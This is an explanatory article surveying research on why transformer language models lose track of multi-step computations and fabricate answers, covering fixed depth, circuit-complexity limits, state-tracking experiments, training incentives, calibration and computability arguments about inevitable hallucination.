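# Why language models lose track of steps and make up answers, and whether the transformer architecture is to blame

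## What the two failures are and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one short piece at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and most current models use a neural network design called the transformer. Researchers have long studied two errors that language models make. A model sometimes loses track of a value partway through a task with several steps, or produces an invented answer when it should output "I don't know".

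Multiplication shows how a model can lose a value. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) describes a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to pick two numbers and multiply them. It picked 1405 and 1421 and immediately gave the product as 1996025, but the correct product is 1996505. Only the hundreds and tens digits are wrong, so a reader would probably not notice the error without redoing the multiplication.

A fabrication is a specific, plausible, false answer given as if it were known. Much of the literature calls it hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report how three assistants answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund and said it was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and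 DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the assistants said it didn't know or asked for context.

GPT-4's error is three years old, and results now vary widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers, giving them ten solved examples and no room for working. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% to 99.3%, but the figures do not rank the models because serving conditions differed between providers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) points out that commercial assistants also often pass larger calculations to a calculator or code. The failure is therefore clearest when a model has to answer at once and without tools.

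### How a transformer produces one token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Bolton and colleagues, the Qwen models split a number into single-digit tokens, while Llama 3 treats a number of up to three digits as one token.

The transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is known as sampling. It adds that token to the text, and the process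 starts again for the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Small multiplications make the work inside the layers easier to picture. To find 12 × 34, take the columns from the right. The units column holds 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column holds 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so its digit is 0 and it carries 1. The hundreds column holds 1 × 3 = 3, and the carried 1 brings it to 4. The product is 408. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers counted from the right, starting at zero, then

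sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k
cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10
rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

where cₖ is a digit of the product and rₖ is the carry to the next column, with no carry into the units column. Every digit thus depends on its own column and, through the carries, on all the columns to its right.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers correctly, and traces where the model stores these quantities. In the first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits, and the model stores information about each pair's product in the hidden state of an earlier token. When the model writes a digit of the answer, attention in the second layer retrieves the stored products needed to compute it.

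Their model writes the units digit first. An ordinary assistant writes the product from the left, so it has to commit to the leading digit before writing the digits whose carries may change it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) judges that working out the leading digit exactly in one go is most likely impossible, and suggests that a model may round instead. For example, 592 × 392 is close to 600 × 400, which is enough to get the first digit. Rounding would fit Bolton and colleagues' finding that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave a wrong product, it was off by only 1.1% on average.

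### Fixed depth, and where an intermediate result can survive

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each token passes through the same number whether the question is easy or hard. This property is called fixed depth. A person, by contrast, takes more steps to do a longer multiplication. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) looked for a counterpart to this in language models by intervening on their internal states, and found that more complex problems did not shift the computation to deeper layers.

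Fixed depth may not be the reason a model gets the product of 1405 and 1421 wrong. Bai and colleagues got a two-layer network to 100% on four-digit products by training it on written-out working and gradually removing the working. With standard training on questions and answers alone, the same network stayed below 1%, and a twelve-layer network did no better. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports a twelve-layer transformer that outputs the product of two fifteen-digit numbers directly. At four digits, then, the depth is sufficient, and the difficulty is getting training to find the method. The theoretical case against fixed depth, which draws on circuit complexity, concerns problems that keep growing while the network stays the same size.

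Depth also limits how the model can use a value after computing it. Inside the network, the value exists only as part of a hidden state. Later tokens can read it through attention, as in the two-layer multiplier, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced it. A computation that stays inside the network must therefore finish by the top layer. The model also cannot overwrite an old value with a new one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) notes that the architecture has no rewritable memory of the kind a general-purpose computer needs.

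The model can also store a value by writing it in the text. A number it has written becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can use it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes such text as external memory and adds that each extra token gives the model another full pass through the layers. The model loses any intermediate result that is in neither its internal activity nor the text.

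Chain of thought is the name for intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In the training data of Bai and colleagues it looks like this:

12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408

The 48 and the 360 no longer have to stay in hidden states while the model works out their sum.

Writing a value down does not guarantee that the model will use it properly. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) warns that the written steps may be incorrect and that later computation may ignore them. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which the model Qwen3-8B had to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but then gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898. The model got the tens digit wrong even though the addition was simple and both numbers appeared only a line or two above.

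### Training, abstention and calibration

None of this explains what a model has learned to say. That comes from training, which has two main stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns only from examples of what people write. Suppose the model must continue "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and its training data never included his birthday. People follow those words with a date, so a date is the likely continuation, but nothing in the training data shows which date is correct. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

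Post-training uses example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, and it can change the model's behaviour a great deal. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models pretrained on multiplications, with the working written out in only a tenth or a quarter of the samples. These models got almost nothing right when they always chose the most probable token. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers then raised their accuracy to about 100%. A network that seems to fail completely after pretraining may therefore still be capable of the task.

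A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still fabricate. If it has no information about someone's birthday, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates accurately reflects its uncertainty, but sampling will pick one date, and the reader sees only that date.

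### Why the two failures appear together

A wrong product is also a specific, plausible, false answer, so the two failures overlap in practice. Each also makes the other more likely. For example, a model that has skipped a step often invents something to fill the gap.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested for this. One test asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT whether certain numbers were prime, using 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes. Across this and two similar tests, both models began with a plain "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before writing any working. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is actually 9685. In a separate conversation, it answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Over the three tests, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims when they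 were presented alone, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

The false factorisation therefore did not come from a gap in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model guessed the opening "no" because it could not work out the answer in a single pass, and then continued in a way that fitted the "no". Someone who reads only the final text sees a fabricated fact, but the error began when the model answered without doing the calculation.

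Unlike the product of 1405 and 1421, the expansion of PGGB can't be worked out from the question. If the model did not learn it in training, it can look the term up, ask, or abstain. Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attribute mistakes in counting a word's letters to a poor fit between model and task, since the model handles tokens rather than letters. They attribute errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, to the lack of a learnable pattern in the data. Extra steps might keep a model from losing track of a calculation without keeping it from making up facts, which is a good reason to consider the evidence on each failure separately.

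### Four meanings of "intrinsic"

People who argue about these failures often ask whether the failures are intrinsic to language models. The word "intrinsic" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

A failure may come from the transformer architecture itself, because its fixed number of layers limits what it can compute. A network that could repeat its layers as often as a problem required would avoid this failure, and an ordinary transformer might avoid it by writing out its steps.

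The failure may instead come from learning to predict text, in which case the architecture hardly matters. Any system that learns to continue documents as people write them will tend to put a date after "was born on", even if the right date wasn't in its training data.

Post-training and scoring are a third possible source. OpenAI gives the example of a test that awards marks only for correct answers, where a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" scores nothing. Developers who choose between models on such tests will favour those that guess. The failure is therefore "intrinsic" only in a weak sense, because developers could change the scoring and keep the same network.

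Finally, any learner with finite data has limits. OpenAI gives the example of an algorithm that has to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Birthdays are essentially random, so the algorithm will make errors no matter how advanced it is. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for arbitrary facts. It holds for every learning algorithm, transformer or not, though it loosens as the model becomes less calibrated. Such a limit means there are things a system cannot know, but OpenAI says the system doesn't have to make up an answer, because a model can abstain.

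Three explanations of the failures use these meanings in different ways. The first is that a transformer has too few sequential steps to follow a long procedure. This explanation relies on fixed depth and applies most directly to lost values. The second is that no language model can avoid fabrication, because of limits that would apply to any learner. The third is that training and scoring teach models to guess. It combines text prediction with the incentives of later training. Like the second, it also relies on the learner being finite, which explains why there are always some questions on which a model can only guess.

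## The view that a transformer has too few sequential steps to follow a long procedure

Some tasks, such as following a chess game from its list of moves or running a computer program line by line, are chains of updates, each changing the result of the one before. Researchers use the term "state tracking" for keeping the current result correct through such a chain. According to the fixed-depth argument, a long enough chain needs more sequential steps than a transformer's layers provide, so the model loses track of the result and has to guess.

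### What a circuit of fixed depth can compute

The formal version of the argument comes from circuit complexity, which studies how many simple logic gates a problem requires and how they must be arranged. A circuit takes in a string of bits and passes them through gates to produce an output. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on the same level can work at once, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

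The argument involves two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve at a depth that does not depend on the input length. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

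Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in a single pass a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that for an input of n tokens, the network stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision, which is enough to record a position in the text but too little for one hidden state to hold all of a long input. The intuition behind the proof is that threshold circuits can do the arithmetic of one layer at a fixed depth, and a fixed number of such layers still has a fixed depth.

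The limit arises because a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which is also what makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They add that the limits might help a model learn by narrowing the range of solutions it can settle on, but they have no evidence for this.

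### Five cups and eight swaps

The standard example of a problem probably outside TC0 is a kind of shell game. Objects A to E lie under five cups in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and the player has to work out where each object ends up.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Objects in positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
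| 3 | 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | D C E B A |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | D C E A B |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | D E C A B |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | A E C D B |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | A E B D C |

Object A goes from position 1 to 3, 5, 4, and back to 1. A player who misses one swap will usually get the rest wrong too. The order also matters. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, A would be in position 3 after them instead of position 5, so counting how often each swap occurs would not give the answer.

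*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) tests state tracking with the S5 word problem, where S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The problem is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as a given sequence of them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why this is thought to be hard. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the problem is complete for NC1, meaning that any problem in NC1 can be translated into it. If circuits of fixed depth could solve it for sequences of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. So if the classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one pass for all sequences of every length.

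A network of fixed depth can handle rearrangements of four objects because they break down into simple counters and memory cells, but rearrangements of five objects can't be broken down this way.

Merrill and colleagues also translate the game into more familiar tasks, such as five people trading coins or a Python program swapping entries in a list. In chess, a fixed series of twelve moves makes two pieces change places. A model that can't solve the S5 problem therefore can't follow every possible series of chess moves, at least when the notation gives only each move's starting and target squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. The difficulty thus depends on how the task is written as well as on how many changes it contains.

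### The same game in three rounds

Eight swaps do not require eight steps in a row. Swaps 1 and 2 can be combined into one rearrangement, which moves whatever is in position 1 to position 5, position 3 to 1, and position 5 to 3. At the same time, other parts of a network can combine swaps 3 and 4, swaps 5 and 6, and swaps 7 and 8. The second round combines these four results into two, and the third round combines those two into one:

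swaps 1 to 4: 1→5, 2→4, 3→2, 4→1, 5→3
swaps 5 to 8: 1→4, 2→5, 3→2, 4→3, 5→1
swaps 1 to 8: 1→1, 2→3, 3→5, 4→4, 5→2

The last line puts A in position 1, B in 3, C in 5, D in 4 and E in 2, as in the table.

Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so n swaps take about log₂ n rounds. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can do this for any system with a finite number of states, and that its layers do not have to get wider as the sequence gets longer. If each round took two layers, forty layers would be enough for a million swaps. The limit on S5 is real if the conjecture holds, but a network with dozens of layers could still follow long sequences of swaps.

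Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is easier. Pairwise combination also solves it in about log₂ n rounds, but a transformer can do it faster because the order of the bits doesn't matter. One attention layer can count all the 1s at once, and the small network after it can work out whether the count is odd. Parity is therefore in TC0, and in principle a single layer is enough at any length. No one knows of a comparable shortcut for S5, and none exists if TC0 and NC1 differ.

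### Shortcuts that fail on longer inputs

These constructions show that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking problems, where the models had to give the state after every step of a 100-step sequence. On every problem, including S5, the best model got more than 99% right on new sequences of the same length. There were far too many possible sequences for the models to have memorised them. However, training was unstable, and these figures are for the best of 20 runs.

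Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. A shortcut can be exactly correct, but those their models learned worked poorly outside the training conditions. The parity models trained on strings in which about half the bits were 1s, and their accuracy fell when the share of 1s changed. This would be expected if a model counted the 1s and had learned which counts are odd only for the counts it saw often. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every step, stayed at 100% in the same tests.

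The TC0 bound can't explain the failure on longer strings for parity, because parity is in TC0. The architecture may still be partly responsible, because it allowed a method based on counting, and training produced that method instead of one that updates a state.

Merrill and colleagues tested whether this bound affects transformers in practice. They trained models on three problems, each with 60 possible states. The first was a version of S5 limited to the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, which is just as hard as the full problem. The second was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. In the third, order matters but the problem is still in TC0. They measured how many layers a model needed to get over 90% of sequences right. For the version of S5, that number rose with sequence length, as the theory predicts. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also reports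 that the depth theory requires for problems of this type closely matches the depth at which training succeeds.

But the number of layers needed also rose for the order-dependent problem inside TC0. Merrill and colleagues give two possible reasons. Transformers may be able to solve only some of the problems in TC0, or a fixed-depth solution may exist but be hard to find through training. A growing need for layers therefore doesn't prove that a task is beyond a network of fixed depth.

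### Looking up one fact through another

Many questions take only two steps. To find the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, a model has to identify the father and then look up his birthday. This is function composition, in which the result of one lookup becomes the input to the next. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit on function composition in transformers that does not depend on any conjecture about circuits.

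Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n women, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Suppose also that a single transformer layer has to produce the answer at the token "John". The layer hasn't yet retrieved the name of John's mother, so it can't pick out her profession. It has to take in a blend of the whole list of professions and extract the answer from that.

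This blend has a limited size. Each attention head computes a weighted average, to which the list of professions contributes d numbers for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom. With H heads and p bits per number, the list contributes H(d + 1)p bits in total. If there are n possible professions, recording one for each of n women takes n log₂ n bits. The layer must therefore fail on some prompts whenever

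H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

because two different lists of professions then produce the same blend. When the question is about a woman whose profession differs between the two lists, the layer gives the same answer for both, and at least one of those answers is wrong. If R is the difference between the two sides of the inequality, the layer is wrong on at least a fraction R / (3n log₂ n) of random cases.

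For example, a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can take in 198,144 bits. The bound applies to this layer once each list has a little over 14,000 entries. At 20,000 entries per list, the layer must be wrong at least 10% of the time.

The result covers only one layer. Peng and colleagues say that it breaks down for several layers, although they suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness. They also point out that, by the same proof, a single layer can't reliably answer even a simpler question, such as "where was Einstein born?" at the end of a prompt that lists many birthplaces. Two layers can do this, since the first can carry Einstein's name to the final position and the second can use it to look up the birthplace. The result therefore can't explain why a model with dozens of layers gets a two-step question wrong.

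Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to deeper models. Their task is a chain of L functions, each of which uses the result of the one before. They proved that L layers can't solve it when

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt, while L + 1 layers can solve it with a small network. This is strong evidence that depth matters, because one extra layer can make up for an enormous difference in width. It also needs no unproven conjecture. But the bound doesn't apply to models of realistic size. With two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, while Hdp for the layer in the example above is 196,608.

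### What trained models do with a series of changes

The theorems concern what a network could compute at best. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how trained models handle changes described in ordinary English. The prompts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and end with a question about what one box contains. Most of the analysis uses CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

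The model might have updated a picture of all the boxes as it read. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer. Probes trained to identify which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects that the prompt had mentioned. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box being asked about were right almost 90% of the time. The model had therefore put together the contents of that one box without keeping track of the others.

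Tang and colleagues found no evidence from probes that the model goes through the changes to that box in order, one layer after another. If it did, the probes should find the box's earlier contents in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones. The model seems instead to gather all the relevant events at once, after the question appears.

The method has a weakness in handling removals. When the prompt says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model attaches a "removed" tag to the jar, which makes it less likely to name the jar later. The tag that affects the answer doesn't depend on the box. This works in the original test because each object appears only once, so an object removed from its box isn't in any other box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail in three other situations and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out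 the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the prompt removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag inside the network brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the failed cases, which is good evidence that the tag causes these errors. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama-13B in only 24% of the failures with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

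These results support part of the argument from fixed depth, since the models handle a sequence of events with a non-sequential method. But they don't show that the models ran out of layers. As Merrill and colleagues note, this way of describing boxes and objects does not produce an NC1-complete problem. The hat and pills prompts each contain only one removal. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models have little need to update a state, because the text names every object and every box explicitly. The larger model also did better in all three situations and almost never lost the peach.

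### When the current state is too deep in the network

There is another way in which depth could cause trouble, even for a short chain. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe an update as

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where sₜ is the state after step t and xₜ is the new input. Since later tokens can use a value only in a higher layer than the one that produced it, each update moves the state higher, until it reaches the top. Long before that, the lower layers are already working without it.

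Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing rod and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash first took this to be a river bank and recommended footwear for fishing. When asked whether the bank would have a cash machine, it said this was highly likely. Work on Gemma2-9B, which they cite, suggests how this can happen. The word was resolved to mean a river bank only in the model's deeper layers, so it was still ambiguous in the lower layers when they processed the later question. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this mistake much less often.

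Their other example fits the explanation less well. They asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, and then "higher" to 70, contradicting both earlier answers. Staying consistent in this game doesn't take a long chain of updates. The model only needs the lowest guess that got "lower" and the highest that got "higher", and it can find both by comparing the earlier guesses in any order. Limited depth is an even weaker explanation for a mistake by Gemini 3 Thinking, which chose 42 in its written reasoning and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. According to Mozer and colleagues, the number was part of the model's input, so every layer could have used it.

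Mozer and colleagues accept that logarithmic depth is enough for many of these problems, but reply that the proofs only show that solutions exist, and a model may never learn them. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim from one about what transformers can compute to one about what they learn in training.

### What the proofs leave open

Merrill and Sabharwal limit the scope of their theorem in three ways. It applies only to sufficiently long inputs, without specifying how long, so a transformer may still solve the same problem on short ones. It also concerns exact solutions, which must be right in every case, so a model that is right on 99% of shell games does not contradict it. Finally, it covers a single pass, so it does not apply to a model that reads back its own chain of thought.

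Multiplication is a common example in this debate, but the theorem gives no reason to think that transformers can't do it. Peng and colleagues connect failures at multiplication to the problem of evaluating an arbitrary circuit of arithmetic operations, which transformers can't solve in general if certain standard conjectures hold. Long multiplication is one such circuit, but a special case can be much easier than the general problem. Merrill and colleagues cite a 2001 proof that TC0 contains even the multiplication of a list of large integers.

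Current models also do a good deal of arithmetic without writing out the steps. The best model in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues got almost every four-digit product right this way. It evidently has enough depth for the task, so another model's low score is weak evidence of a limit that all transformers share.

### A network that could multiply but did not learn to

Bai and colleagues provide the clearest case of a network that fails at something it is able to do. Their two-layer transformer learned four-digit multiplication from written working that they gradually removed, but not from questions and answers alone. The model trained only on questions and answers got about 81% of the individual digits right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the other four.

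Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time. Some of these changes should have altered the middle digits of the failed model's answer but did not. The model had learned a partial solution that further training did not improve. Their twelve-layer model got stuck in the same way.

They then tried a different remedy, training the model to predict the column total, including the carry, along with each digit of the answer. For 12 × 34 these totals are 8, 10 and 4. The training data contained no written working, and the model still had only two layers, but it now got 99% of products right.

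This remedy is specific to multiplication. It requires someone who already knows the method to choose a useful intermediate value, which is rarely possible for the varied tasks people give an assistant. Bai and colleagues also hold the architecture partly responsible, in combination with ordinary training. They think a transformer trained only to predict the next token has difficulty learning to connect distant digits.

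*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to involve distant connections only because the numbers are written in a single line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. That model repeats a local step, so its success doesn't show that the task would be equally easy for a network of fixed depth. But it suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how the problem is presented to a transformer, which adding layers would not change.

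## The view that no language model can avoid fabrication

Some researchers hold that better training can reduce fabrication but never end it. One argument, based on computability theory (the study of what computer programs can and can't calculate), is that every model gets some questions wrong. Another is that a model trained on text has no contact with the world, so it can't detect when it has no basis for an answer.

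A model that can't answer a question correctly can still abstain, so showing that fabrication is inevitable requires ruling out abstention as well as perfect accuracy.

### Diagonalisation

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the computability argument. They set aside the problem of defining truth in the real world and imagine a simpler one, in which a function f gives the single correct answer to every question. This function is computable, meaning that some program could work out all its answers. The model is also a program, and it always finishes and outputs something. It learns from examples of questions paired with f's answers. If hᵢ is the model after i examples, Xu and colleagues count it as hallucinating when

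for every i, there is some question s with hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s)

In other words, no amount of training makes the model right about everything.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each possible question, and each cell contains that model's answer to that question. In this small example the answers are whole numbers.

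| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **1** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | **6** |
| Correct answer, f | 5 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The last row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 is wrong on question 1, and so on. Every model on the list therefore differs from f on at least one question, however long the list is. Yet f is computable, because a program can run the relevant model and add 1 to its answer.

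More training doesn't help, because the model at each stage of its training gets its own row. Xu and colleagues number the rows so that the model in row k has seen at most k examples, all from questions before question k. So f can still differ from the model's answer to question k.

They then strengthen the result by requiring f's answer to question k to differ from the answer of every model in rows 0 to k, as it already does in the table. Model k is then wrong on every question from question k onwards, so each model is wrong infinitely often.

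The list can contain any collection of models that a program could generate one by one. One such collection consists of every model whose running time stays within a fixed power of the input length, which Xu and colleagues say includes all existing language models. For computable models in general, they prove the weaker result that each model has its own f that it fails to match. Another model could match that f, since f is computable.

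The proof doesn't refer to layers, attention or tokens. It applies equally to a recurrent network or a program written by hand, so it gives no reason to blame the transformer. It also doesn't explain a typical fabrication such as an invented birthday. Giving someone's birthday requires a record of the date but hardly any computation. Xu and colleagues accept that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

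### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. They prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that no possible model can match. But they argue that the number of questions a model gets wrong doesn't determine how often it is wrong.

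Suppose people ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question from 20 onwards wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but people ask one of them only about once in a million times.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. This requires enough correct training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the questions people later ask. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the training questions with their answers and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare and the number of shorter ones is finite, so with enough examples the program stores nearly everything people ask.

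Rote Memorizer could need an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no other method needs much less, unless it can assume something about the structure of language. They don't propose Rote Memorizer as a practical system. Their result shows that diagonalisation can't explain why a model makes errors at any noticeable rate, but it doesn't show that realistic training makes errors rare. Proving a minimum error rate requires a different kind of argument, such as the statistical one that Kalai and colleagues give for calibrated models.

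The same objection applies to an argument described in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). That argument reduces detecting a model's hallucinations to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case, but we can't infer from this how often a detector would fail on the questions people ask.

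### When a model may decline to answer

Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, a model that outputs "I don't know" is hallucinating unless that is f's answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which proves a similar theorem, also treats silence or refusal as a failure. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate.

These definitions count failures to answer as hallucinations. Rote Memorizer, which returns only correct answers and blanks, can therefore "hallucinate" on infinitely many questions without ever stating a falsehood.

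Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but argue that a model that answers a question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. They are right, because whatever the model answers, someone can define an f that gives a different answer. But the same is true of a person, since no answer is right in every formal world. It doesn't follow that a model must be wrong about the actual world.

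Diagonalisation can also produce a question about the actual world. A program can ask a model whether the program will print "yes" or "no", then print "no" if the model answers "yes", and print "yes" if the model gives any other answer. Both "yes" and "no" are therefore wrong answers. If the model answers "I don't know", the program prints "yes", but the model's answer isn't false.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that reason consistently, meaning that they give the same answer to equivalent questions however they are worded. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. It can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but to never be wrong it has to work out, at least implicitly, when to say so. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* doesn't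 apply the theorem directly to current models, because it doesn't claim that they are consistent in this sense.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) formally describes what a system loses by abstaining. A system can avoid all errors by never answering, so the paper examines how many questions it can be guaranteed to answer correctly. Take a set A of questions whose answer is yes and a set B of questions whose answer is no. A system that answered all of them correctly would separate A from B, but computability theory provides pairs of sets that no program can separate. On such a pair, a system that never gives a wrong answer has to abstain at least once. The result is therefore a trade-off between avoiding false answers and answering more questions, but it doesn't force a model to fabricate.

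### Tasks that need more computation than a model performs

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the amount of computation a transformer does. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they estimate this at about N²d operations, because attention compares every token with every other. Like the model's depth, the number of operations doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the task is to explain renewable energy or to solve an equation.

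A model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than it performs. Sikka and Sikka support this with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that some problems are solvable within a given time limit but not within one that grows sufficiently more slowly. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate if the prompt contains a task whose complexity is at least n³, where n is smaller than N. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

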